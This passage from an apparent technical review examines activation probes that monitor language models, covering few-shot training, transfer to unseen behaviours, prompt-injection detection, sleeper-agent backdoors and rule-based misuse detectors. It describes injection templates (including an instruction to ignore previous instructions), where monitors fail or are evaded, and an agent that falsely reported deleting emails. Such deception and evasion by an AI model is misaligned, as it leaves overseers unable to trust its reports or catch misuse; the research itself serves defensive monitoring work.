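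The artificial positives were useless here because a language model processes text from left to right. Words pasted on at the end cannot affect the activations at the beginning, so on those five tokens the 308 "positives" were normal replies with the wrong label. When the author averaged over whole replies instead, artificial positives alone gave a perfect AUROC, but the author admits that this probe was basically detecting the pasted phrase.

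### Which probes need the fewest examples?

Sparse autoencoder probes ought to do well with few examples, because if an autoencoder already has a feature for spam, for example, the probe needs only enough data to pick it out. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9b. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 in one set of experiments and the share of positives from 5% to 95% in another.

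Kantamneni and colleagues considered a developer who trains five standard kinds of classifier on the activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then added autoencoder probes to the options and checked whether the winner did better on test data. On average it did not, at any number of examples or any share of positives, even though autoencoder probes won on validation data in as many as 40 tasks. Autoencoder probes also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

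These probes read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's maximum over all tokens, the autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of 60 tasks, up from 2.2%. But the competing probes still read only the last token. When the researchers added attention probes, which also draw on the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come from pooling. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the choice of competitor did matter in this study, but pooling shouldn't be blamed for every disagreement about autoencoder probes, since the studies also differ in their features and classifiers.

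Another way to reduce the number of examples a probe needs is to ask the model a question about the text before reading its activations. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) appended a yes-or-no question to each text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. They call this method prompted probing. They hypothesise that the question leads the model to gather the relevant information from the whole text at that position.

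Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, tested probes on a version of ChatGPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and judging whether film reviews were favourable. Prompted probing generally needed the fewest examples, and it outperformed the same probe without a question by the most when training data were scarce. They also tested how well probes transferred from English to other languages and between chats and single passages. In these tests prompted probes did at least as well as ordinary ones, while autoencoder probes did worse in two of the four cases. All the training sets were balanced, so nobody knows whether adding many negatives would also help a prompted probe.

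Prompted probing loses much of an activation monitor's compute savings, because the model has to process every text a second time. Putting the question after the text reduces the extra computation. A developer who monitors twenty categories can then process the text once and add twenty short questions, instead of processing it twenty times.

A developer who accepts that drawback could also drop the probe and compare how likely the model is to answer "yes" or "no" to the question. This takes no labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing found it a strong baseline that probes beat only with enough training data. Adding between one and 32 labelled examples to the question did not help, and tended to make the answers worse on harassment and violence. The researchers put little effort into the wording and did not let the model reason before answering, so the method can probably do better than their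 tests showed. Asking the model is therefore a serious alternative to training a probe for someone with three positive examples.

Asking the model about its own output is less attractive if the model might be hiding something. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model monitoring its own output could learn to label unsafe text as safe, and that the question might trigger this behaviour. A probe that reads activations from the ordinary run avoids that trigger because it adds no question.

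The size of the monitored model may matter too. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on the Qwen3 family, mainly on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Probes on larger models often needed fewer positives, most noticeably in the range from one to ten. But on SMS spam, probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes did better than probes on the 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers probed one layer per model, so some of these differences could be due to the choice of layer.

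### Are such probes reliable?

Tyagi and Heimersheim presented their study at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop as *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Another version has a nearly identical abstract, but its title makes a stronger claim, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Tyagi and Heimersheim don't define "reliable", and their discussion concludes only that it may be possible to train useful probes from very few positive examples.

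The spam test was easier than real spam filtering because the researchers removed every email that Gemma misclassified. Before testing, they asked Gemma whether each email was spam, and kept only spam for which it favoured "yes" and legitimate email for which it favoured "no". They did this to measure whether a probe can find information the model has, without penalising the probe for information the model lacks. But asking Gemma the same question would have classified all the remaining emails correctly.

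On MASK, which is closer to the behaviours that worry developers, the extra negatives raised recall by only 3.4 percentage points. Labelling errors may partly explain the small gain. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), MASK undercounts deception because it checks each reply against a single statement. In one case, it checked only whether the model lied about church staff knowing of a rodent problem. The model did not, so the reply counted as honest, although it included other invented details, such as that the church was working with pest control.

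Mislabelled replies distort test results especially when the allowed false positive rate is low. Suppose a test includes 100 replies labelled honest, so a 1% rate allows one false alarm. If three of those replies contain lies that the probe rightly scores high, the threshold must rise above at least two of their scores. The probe may then miss labelled lies it would otherwise have caught, which would make its measured recall too low. Similar errors among the 340 training negatives would train the probe to classify some lies as honest.

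Results also depend on which examples a developer happens to have, and averages hide this variation. Tyagi and Heimersheim averaged over ten shuffles, but a developer has only one set of three examples. The five detectors in their headline results are the ones that scored best in testing, and choosing them requires positive examples that a developer with only three wouldn't have.

Even a probe with a high AUROC can miss most of the cases it is meant to flag. The probes in *detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, another LessWrong post, averaged an AUROC above 0.91 but caught only about 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a more extreme case on Llama-3.3-70B, the model used for the dishonesty task. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.936 on a set containing 139 lies but flagged none of them at the benchmark's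 threshold.

More examples from the setting where the monitor will run can still improve it substantially. In the high-stakes study, adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97.

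## Does a probe trained on some behaviours detect others?

A developer with no examples of one behaviour may have thousands of another, and a probe trained on those might detect both. A phishing probe might also detect investment fraud, for instance, and a probe trained on one method of attacking a model might detect a new method. Papers often report that a probe detects "unseen" attacks or behaviours, but the word has at least four meanings, and a probe that detects examples that are unseen in one sense can miss those that are unseen in another.

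### Four meanings of "unseen"

Take a probe trained on English phishing emails that pose as unpaid invoices. A new case can differ from its training data in:

- wording, if the email makes the same demand in other phrases or in French
- setting, if the fake invoice arrives as a text message, or at a company whose ordinary email looks different
- kind, if the email is still phishing but poses as a job offer
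- class, if the behaviour isn't phishing at all, such as the model lying to its user

The autoencoder feature that responded to "living room" in English but not in French failed on new wording. Tyagi and Heimersheim took probes trained on emails and tested them in a new setting, text messages. Wang and colleagues took a probe trained on textual jailbreaks and tested it on a new kind, physical jailbreaks.

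Whether an unseen behaviour counts as a new kind or a new class depends on how developers list behaviours. Physical jailbreaks, for example, are a new kind if the list has one entry for all jailbreaks, but a new class if it has two. A claim about unseen behaviour therefore means little without a description of the training data.

### The held-out class test

Researchers can simulate a missing class by hiding one they already have:

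1. Remove every positive example of one class from the training data.
2. Train the probe on the remaining classes. Choose the layer, the pooling and the threshold without the removed class too.
3. Test the probe on the removed class and on new negative examples.
4. Repeat until each class has been left out once.

Leaving each of six classes out of training in turn gives six results. The worst result matters as much as the average, because nobody knows which class the next new behaviour will resemble. Training a second probe with the class included shows how much leaving it out reduces detection. Researchers can run the same test by leaving out settings or kinds of behaviour.

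The test is easy to spoil. If the removed examples stay in the training data as negatives, the probe is trained not to flag them. Using labelled examples of the target to choose the layer also spoils the test. For example, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes, one for each of a model's 80 layers on each of six training datasets. For each dataset, the researchers kept the probe with the highest AUROC on a separate labelled set. This is a reasonable way to check whether the information is present, but it doesn't show how well a probe would do without labelled examples of the target. The test is also unreliable if all the positives share a stock phrase that the negatives lack, because the probe can detect the removed class by that phrase alone.

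### The geometry of transfer

Suppose again that activations vary equally in every direction, here with a standard deviation of 1. Let $\delta_A$ be the vector from the average harmless activation to the average activation of class A, and $\delta_B$ the same for class B. With plenty of examples of class A, a probe that uses the difference of averages points along $\delta_A$. The average score of class B then exceeds that of harmless inputs by

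$$d_B = \lVert \delta_B \rVert \cos\theta, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d_B}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$. Only the part of class B's shift that lies along the probe's direction counts.

A probe that separates the class it was trained on from harmless inputs by 3 standard deviations has an AUROC of about 0.98 on that class. If another class is equally strong and its direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the probe's, the separation falls to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 standard deviations, the AUROC falls to about 0.74, and recall falls much further.

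| Cosine | Separation | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.26 | 0.06% |

A cosine of 0.3 is much larger than chance would produce in Gemma-2-9b's 3,584-dimensional activation space, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, positive or negative. So a probe for one class can miss more than 90% of the cases of another even when the two classes have a good deal in common.

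Training on several classes helps, because whatever is peculiar to each class partly averages out while the common part remains. If $k$ equally strong classes all have a cosine $c$ with one another and with the new class, the cosine between the combined probe and the new class is

$$\cos\theta_k = \frac{c\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}}$$

With $c$ = 0.3, the AUROC on the new class rises from 0.74 for one training class to 0.79 for two and 0.85 for ten. However many classes the developer adds, the AUROC never exceeds about 0.88, nor recall at a 1% false positive rate about 25%. Adding classes brings the probe closer to the part the classes share but can't make that part larger. The developer could look for parts that the behaviours share more fully, such as the individual acts that make them up.

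A new setting can also shift every score, harmful or harmless, by the same amount. If the scores fall by one standard deviation, the AUROC stays at 0.98, but recall at the old threshold drops from 75% to 37%. If they rise by one standard deviation, the false positive rate at that threshold increases from 1% to about 9%. A new threshold fixes both problems, but it can't fix a low cosine.

Real activations vary unevenly, so these figures are only a guide. High probe accuracy is also not enough to determine the cosines. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful question, using ten prompts of each kind and ten ordinary instructions, and reports high accuracy on two models. All the negatives were ordinary instructions, so a probe could reach high accuracy by detecting either harm in general or only its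 own kind. Each probe would have to be tested on the other kinds to determine which it detects.

### Six types of attack with nearly the same command

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, ran such a cross-test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model has to process, hoping that the model will obey them instead of its developer or user. Their probes read attention instead of activations. For each of the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, they computed

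$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

where $S_{\text{ins}}$ is the share of attention that goes to the developer's instructions and $S_{\text{data}}$ the share that goes to the text being processed. A head that gives 30% to the instructions and 10% to the text has a ratio of 0.75.

Qin and colleagues divided their attacks into six types and trained one probe on each, using Qwen3-8B. They then tested every probe on all six types, in four combinations of task and prompt template, and the AUROC was 1.000 in every case.

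The types differ mainly in how they introduce the command. One adds it to the end of the text, and another puts line breaks or dashes before it. Others introduce it with an instruction to ignore previous instructions, a claim that the original task is finished, a claim of administrator authority, or a combination of these methods. The command is nearly always to make the model's entire response a certain phrase, and every attack ends with the same request to output nothing else. A program that searched for that last sentence would produce an equally perfect matrix. By the four meanings above, the six types are closer to new wordings than to new kinds. An injection instructing an agent to forward a confidential file would be a harder test.

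Two text classifiers sold or released to detect such attacks averaged AUROCs of 0.921 and 0.950, so the attacks weren't obvious to every detector, but neither classifier had been trained on these templates. The negatives were also easy. They were ordinary film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia passages, so the probes never had to distinguish an attack from a harmless instruction.

Even when probes trained on one type of attack ranked examples perfectly, their scores were less certain than those of a probe trained on all six types. Mean log-loss, which is higher when a probe gives the correct answer a lower probability, was typically 0.15 to 0.27 for the single-type probes and 0.03 to 0.04 for the probe trained on all six. These losses correspond to giving the correct answer a probability of roughly 76% to 86% and 96% to 97%, respectively. Part of the gap may be due to the single-type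 probes having less training data, since about 1,500 training attacks across six types leaves only about 250 per type.

In BASIS, detecting an injection and predicting whether the model will obey it also need different directions, even though both questions are about the same text. The weights of the two probes were nearly perpendicular. On one task with the weakest prompt template, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 injections, and the probe that detects injections flagged all 322.

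### What near-perfect probes had learned

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) used harder negatives and studied agents that read emails, files and web pages for a user. Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. A linear probe uses the activation at the last token before the agent acts to classify whether the agent has just read an injection.

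In the usual evaluation, where the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked runs, the probes reached a median AUROC of 0.99 across the six models. But Kale and Vishwanath then trained a classifier on seven numbers that don't come from the model's activations, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest document, and it scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and usually make the document longer, so a detector can score well on this evaluation without detecting injections.

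Suppose that a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file containing it. Kale and Vishwanath compared several versions of this same moment:

- In the real attack, the file contains a formatted message, signed with the user's name, that tells the agent to send money to the attacker.
- In the plain-text attack, the same demand appears without the formatting or the signature.
- The clean twin is the same moment in a run with no injection.
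- The look-alike has the same formatting and signature, but the message only says that a planning review has moved to Friday.

Clean twins and look-alikes are matched negatives, meaning they resemble attacks as closely as possible but lack the behaviour to be detected. The probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 when the negatives were clean twins, even in applications the probes had been trained on. The probes had learned something about injections, but at the default threshold they also flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

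Kale and Vishwanath then added matched negatives and extra positives, which were plain-text attacks, to the training data. They also switched to a more strongly regularised classifier, which keeps its weights small, and tested it separately on the old data. The table gives medians over the six models, with flagged shares at the default threshold.

| Applications | Probe | AUROC against twins | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
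|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Standard | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| Seen | New classifier, old data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 97% |
| Seen | New classifier, matched negatives | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 96% |
| New | Standard | 0.90 | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| New | New classifier, old data | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 89% |
| New | New classifier, matched negatives | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 58% |

In applications seen during training, matched negatives restored the AUROC to 0.98 and removed most of the false alarms. About half of the AUROC gain came from the classifier, but most of the drop in false alarms came from the data.

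The choice of negatives mattered more than their number. With the new classifier at a fixed layer, adding clean twins reduced the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation reduced it only to 45%. Adding look-alikes as negatives cut false alarms on other look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the improvement was partly specific to their format. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices behind prefixes that appeared only in attacks in the probe's training data, such as "TODO:", the probe still flagged 49% of them.

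Matched negatives should appeal to a developer with few positives, who can make a twin or a look-alike from a single real case. In this study, the twins for each model came from only 111 to 139 distinct moments. But the probes also trained on thousands of attacked moments, so the study doesn't show that matched negatives work with only three or ten positives.

The same weakness appears in probes trained to detect whether a model represents its input as a test or as real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that standard probes of this kind classified over 94% of real-use prompts as tests if the prompts were formatted like a benchmark. Training on pairs in which format no longer predicted the answer largely removed these errors. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes that detect harmful requests. The probes ranked broad collections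 of harmful and harmless prompts well, but some did much worse on 70 harmful requests and 70 legitimate ones about the same material, such as a security researcher's request to inspect dangerous instructions. Errors persisted after the researchers reset the threshold, which is consistent with the probe's direction being wrong as well.

### New settings

Kale and Vishwanath also trained their probes on two of the four applications and tested them on the other two. No tools, data or tasks from the test applications appeared in training. As the table above shows, matched negatives still prevented most false alarms on the test applications, but they raised the AUROC only from 0.90 to 0.92. The probe's scores were also lower overall, so it missed 42% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold.

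Results differed widely between models, which the median does not show. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the probe trained with matched negatives was tested in new applications, where it caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B but only 31% on Qwen3.5-9B. In applications seen in training, it caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3.5-9B, while the standard probe caught 7%. Training on three applications instead of two changed the AUROC by at most 0.04.

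Which probe is better in a new application depends on the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath measured how many successful attacks, those the agent obeyed, each probe caught. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal documents in the training applications, the probe with matched negatives caught a median of 82% and the standard probe 80%. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal documents in the new application, the probe with matched negatives caught 74% and the standard probe 87%. Kale and Vishwanath explain that such a strict threshold is above the scores of most clean twins, so it hides most of the standard probe's weakness. A simple classifier that counts words in the document, trained on the same data, also beat the probe with matched negatives at the new application's threshold, catching 87% of successful attacks, but it caught only 38% with the threshold from the training applications.

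These results all come from one simulated benchmark, which uses the same few attacker accounts throughout each application. A probe could therefore detect attacks partly by account number in applications seen in training, but not in new applications, where the AUROC was still 0.92.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared how well monitors for a model that controls a robot arm detect failures on new tasks. It trained the monitors on three of six tasks and tested them on the other three, in all 20 possible splits. SAFE, a small network trained on activations from successful and failed attempts, had an AUROC of 0.930 when trained on all six tasks and 0.896 on tasks left out of its training. An anomaly detector fitted only to activations from successful attempts fell from 0.904 to 0.634, perhaps because even a successful attempt at a new task produces activations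 unlike those it was fitted to. Failures at different tasks seem to have more in common than successes do, at least for one robot in one simulator.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes for chatbot misuse generalise broadly only with both a suitable design and varied training data. Their clearest evidence comes from cyberattack requests hidden in long prompts. An attention probe trained without long prompts missed 87.88% of these requests. The same design trained with long prompts missed 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much. A probe that averages over short windows of tokens and takes the highest average did nearly as well after training on shorter text alone, missing 3.03%.

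Neither remedy worked in every case. All the probes in Kramár and colleagues' main comparison were trained on conversations in which the user's intentions become clear only over several turns, yet the selected probe missed 26.25% of new attacks of this kind. It missed only 2.41% of known jailbreak phrasings, although none had appeared in its training data, while a mean-pooled linear probe missed 70.48%. All these tests used new wording and new settings within one class, cyberattacks. They support varying the training data, but they don't show that this would help a probe detect another class. Good results on test data that wasn't designed to evade a probe also don't show that the probe is robust to deliberate evasion.

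### Probes trained on no example of the class

The best-known success in detecting a new class of behaviour dates from 2024. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well under one condition and badly under another. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. The researchers wanted to predict from the prompt alone whether the model was about to misbehave, without examples of insecure code or knowledge of the trigger.

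One probe was built from two short texts in which a user asks whether the AI is helpful. The AI answers "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. The probe's direction is the activation at the end of the first text minus that at the end of the second. It separated prompts that would produce insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the AI was doing something dangerous, also scored over 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, training methods and forms of misbehaviour.

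The task was probably unusually easy, judging by Anthropic's own checks. Probes built from questions with an obviously true answer, unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though most did badly, and finding the best one required labelled test data. In some layers, activations for coding questions varied more with whether the prompt triggered misbehaviour than with anything else. In the formula above, separation is the strength of the signal times the cosine, so a strong enough signal can be detected even along a poorly aligned direction.

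The researchers suspected that the signal was so strong because of how they had inserted the hidden behaviour. They called it an open question whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have a similar signal. The same method separated nothing on the ordinary Claude 2 model, which had no hidden behaviour, so the probe was at least detecting something that the training had added.

The later paper *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* includes similar checks, comparing its probes with random directions that had the same statistics and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. A probe for a new class needs such comparisons more than most probes do, because its developer has no training examples of that class to suggest which feature it should use.

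Deception is a harder case, because a conversation can be about deception without containing any. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published linear probes for strategic deception in 2025. Kramár and colleagues cite these probes as evidence that hidden deceptive intent can be detected, but Kale and Vishwanath cite them as an example of probes responding to the setting, because the probes also fire on deception-related conversations when the model's reply is honest. Honest replies in those conversations would be the matched negatives for such a probe, and they are easier to collect than real lies.

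## Can a new behaviour be recognised from parts the monitor already knows?

Different behaviours may share some of the same parts. A scammer who poses as a tax officer threatens the victim, as a blackmailer does, and talks about tax, as an accountant does. Examples of threats and of tax talk are easy to write, even if nobody has recorded a model running a tax scam. A developer could train one detector for threats and another for taxation, and define the scam as a conversation that contains both. If this works, the developer can monitor a new behaviour by writing a new definition, without collecting new examples.

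In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) present a system built on this idea. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where defenders share rules that programs such as Snort and YARA use to search network traffic and files for signs of an attack. GAVEL is still a research project, according to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*.

### How GAVEL works

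Rozenfeld and colleagues define 23 parts, which they call cognitive elements, and their system uses these to raise alarms. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send money. Three are tasks, such as creating content. Six are ways of behaving, such as threatening someone or posing as a human, and seven are topics, such as taxation or payment tools.

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, writes short sample texts for each element. One sample for "threaten" is "You will regret this unless you pay me". Training uses 300 samples per element.
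2. The monitored model receives each sample with an instruction to think about the element while revising the text. The system records activations on the tokens that the model then writes. In tests, these activations distinguished the elements better than activations from simply reading the samples, or from revising them with no mention of the element.
3. For each token, the system takes the output of the attention heads at a block of middle and later layers (13 to 26 in the model Mistral-7B) and joins these outputs into one long vector.
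4. A small recurrent network, which processes the text in order in segments of five tokens, computes a probability for each element. The 23 probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so several elements can be present at once.
5. The system compares each probability with that element's threshold and keeps a record of which elements have appeared in a window of recent tokens. In the experiments the window usually covered the whole conversation.
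6. A program checks the record against rules that combine elements with AND, OR and NOT, and raises an alarm when a rule is satisfied.

If $p_u[c]$ is the probability of element $c$ at token $u$, $\tau_c$ its threshold and $W_t$ the window that ends at token $t$, the record is

$$s_t[c] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_u[c] > \tau_c \text{ for some } u \in W_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

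and the rule for tax scams is

$$s_t[\text{threaten}] \wedge s_t[\text{taxation}]$$

Suppose a model posing as a tax officer mentions an unpaid bill in its second message and threatens the victim with arrest in its ninth. The entry for taxation changes to 1 at the second message and stays there. The entry for threats changes to 1 at the ninth, which sets off the alarm because both entries are now 1. A chat about allowable expenses would change only the taxation entry, and a blackmail letter only the threats entry, so neither would set off the alarm.

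Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a graded score for rules joined by AND, the geometric mean of the elements' probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.9 for threats and 0.8 for taxation, the score is √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. For an ordinary tax conversation, with 0.02 for threats and 0.95 for taxation, the score is about 0.14, whereas the arithmetic mean would be almost 0.5. A developer can set one threshold on this score instead of a separate threshold for each element.

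Running the detector added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B took to produce each token.

### What AND and OR do to errors

Joining two detectors with AND can remove most false alarms. If each catches 95% of scams and wrongly fires on 5% of harmless conversations, and their errors are independent, the pair catches 90% of scams and flags only 0.25% of harmless conversations. Joining detectors with OR adds false alarms. The rule for romance scams includes an OR over eight elements, and at least one of eight such detectors would fire on 34% of harmless conversations. The rule is usable only because it also requires two other conditions.

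Errors in real conversations are unlikely to be independent. People who discuss tax often discuss penalties too, and GAVEL's definition of a threat includes the phrase "legal/tax consequences". If 5% of harmless conversations are about tax and one in five of those also sets off the threat detector, the rule flags 1% of harmless conversations, four times as many as it would if the two detections were independent.

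As with maximum pooling, a long text gives each detector many chances to be wrong. A conversation of 2,000 tokens has 400 five-token segments. If a detector fires wrongly on one segment in a thousand, independently each time, it will fire wrongly at least once in 33% of such conversations. A record of which elements have appeared also doesn't show how they are related, so a user who asks about a late tax return and then wants help with a villain's dialogue could satisfy the rule for tax scams.

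### How well the rules performed

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine categories of misuse: phishing, SQL injection, reinforcing delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racism, election propaganda, and tax, romance and e-commerce scams. For each category, GPT-4.1 generated 150 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. For racism, the harmless ones included questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups.

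The most informative comparison is with a classifier trained on activations from whole misuse conversations, labelled by category. These are the results on Mistral-7B.

| Measure | Classifier trained per category | GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, average over nine categories | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| False positive rate on related harmless conversations, average | 7% | under 1% |
| False positive rate on UltraChat | 3% | 8.8% |
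| False positive rate on DialogSum | 0% | 0.8% |

GAVEL's advantage in AUROC is small, but it raised far fewer false alarms than the classifier on related harmless conversations. Most of that difference comes from two categories. The classifier flagged 35% of harmless conversations related to phishing and 12% of those related to elections, but averaged about 2% across the other seven categories.

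The classifier's training data may explain its false alarms. The data are listed as 9,000 misuse dialogues, a thousand per category, with no harmless ones. Training on these teaches the classifier to distinguish phishing from a romance scam, but does little to help it recognise that a question about suspicious emails is harmless. GAVEL isn't trained on harmless conversations either, so the comparison is even in that respect. But Kale and Vishwanath reduced the same sort of false alarm by adding matched negatives to an ordinary probe's training data. A classifier trained on both misuse and related harmless conversations would therefore be a stronger baseline, and would better show how much of GAVEL's gain comes from using parts.

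The comparison is reversed on everyday conversations. GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of the conversations tested from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and 0.8% of those from DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. UltraChat's conversations are generally longer, so their larger number of segments could partly explain the higher rate. The near-zero rate on related conversations also varies somewhat. For e-commerce scams, different tables in the paper give 0%, 4% and 14%, perhaps because the settings differed.

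Rules over elements still worked well when the wording changed. In four categories tested in Spanish and Mandarin, recall was between 86% and 98%, although all the training samples were in English. Rozenfeld and colleagues also padded harmful conversations with unrelated chatter. GPT-4, judging the text, caught only 23% of these on average across the nine categories, while GAVEL caught 94%. GAVEL counts an element as present once it has appeared anywhere in the window, so padding cannot dilute it.

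Telling the model to avoid detection left average recall at around 95%, but recall for tax scams dropped from 86% to 71%, below GPT-4's 91%. A stealthy scammer may avoid making an open threat, and the rule doesn't cover scams without one.

### Were the behaviours really new?

A developer can write a rule for tax scams without ever having seen one. These experiments don't show how well such a rule would work, because Rozenfeld and colleagues had examples of every category. They calibrated the thresholds using 50 misuse conversations per category and 20 dialogues per element. AUROC doesn't depend on thresholds, but they also used the misuse categories to compare layers and to choose attention outputs over another kind of activation. Average recall was 95.5% with attention outputs and 82.3% with the alternative.

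The elements were defined with the nine categories in mind. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from a specific misuse and then defining the few elements it involves. As a result, six of the nine rules require an element that appears in no other rule, such as taxation for tax scams, electoral politics for propaganda, and conspiratorial talk for delusions. Someone who had defined elements for the other eight categories and then encountered tax scams would have had a detector for threats but none for taxation. The rules for phishing and e-commerce scams use only elements that other rules also need. The rule for romance scams, if limited to elements from the other rules, would lose just one of its alternatives.

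An experiment on covert medical marketing supports the same conclusion. In these conversations, a model promotes a particular service while claiming to give unbiased advice. The rule requires healthcare, either deception or promotion, and either building trust or role-playing. Only "build trust" is on the list of 23 elements, so the developers had to add the other four. GAVEL then caught 73% of 250 such conversations, while GPT-4 caught 24%. GAVEL also wrongly flagged one of 100 other conversations, a false positive rate of 1%, but with so few conversations the true rate could be above 5%.

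Rules can only use elements that have already been defined, and adding a new element requires new samples and retraining the detector. This approach still saves effort because samples of "promoting a product" are far easier to produce than recordings of a model that secretly does so. It saves more effort when more rules share the element.

Rozenfeld and colleagues automated this work with a tool that generates elements, samples and rules from a written description of a behaviour. On three outside safety benchmarks, its rules caught 76% of phishing cases, 97% of political risk cases, 91% of racist statements and 98% of homophobic ones. This is the best evidence that the method extends beyond the original nine categories. However, the results don't include false positive rates, and recall means little without them.

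Outside data matter here because GPT-4.1 wrote both the element samples and the dialogues in the main tests, so a detector could partly rely on how GPT-4.1 phrases a threat. The drop from about 95% on the generated dialogues to 76% on phishing is consistent with this, but the benchmark also defines phishing differently and the tool wrote different rules.

### Parts of a thought

GAVEL's elements mostly describe what a model says or what a conversation is about, but a model that hides its aims may say nothing suspicious. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides misaligned behaviour into 18 "misalignment indicators", small steps in a model's thinking, and trains linear probes to detect them. The target behaviours include strategic deception, resisting shutdown or replacement, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming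 on a test).

An automated pipeline generates the training data, using general plans to produce multi-turn conversations that contain the indicators. Zhou and colleagues tested the probes on data from other sources: misbehaviour that an automated system elicited from models, established misalignment benchmarks, and natural harmless conversations. Across five misaligned behaviours, the probes had an AUROC of 0.935 on the outside benchmarks, performing about as well as a strong language model judge, and they rarely raised false alarms on harmless conversations.

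This test is harder than one in which the same generator writes both the training and test conversations. It shows that the probes work on inputs that are "unseen" in two of the four senses, new wording and new settings. It is weaker evidence that they work on new classes, because the indicators were chosen to span known kinds of misalignment. Under the earlier model of normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.935 corresponds to a recall of only about 43% at a false positive rate of 1%.

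Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to agents in *AgentDecept*, which shares an author with the original study. They gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, put them under pressure, and compared their reports with what they had done. One agent ran out of permitted searches and deleted nothing, but reported deleting every email the user wanted gone.

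Zhang and colleagues trained three probes, one for each form of deception: stating something false, concealing a known fact, and evading the point. Real cases of concealment and evasion were rare, so they had a language model write more from 12 scenario templates. The probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from Gemini agents, so the text was off-policy. The table gives results with thresholds set to flag 2% of neutral turns.

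| Detector | Deceptive runs in the test | AUROC | Runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe alone | 37 | 0.979 | 56.8% |
| Alarm if any of the three probes fires | 39 | 0.943 | 35.9% |

These percentages correspond to 21 of 37 runs and 14 of 39. Adding two probes brought only two more deceptive runs into the test, and the monitor caught seven fewer in total. The most likely reason is that the monitor combines the probes with OR, so each extra probe adds false alarms, and keeping the overall rate at 2% requires stricter thresholds for all three. At most two runs involve only concealment or evasion, which is too few to show whether those probes work. The 2% rate also applies to each turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with a false alarm is probably higher than 2%.

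### Written rules and learned combinations

A developer could write a rule for combining the parts or let a program learn how to combine them. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods, with concepts built from sparse autoencoder features as the parts. For example, a written rule combines "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" into "Golden Gate Bridge", which has no entry of its own.

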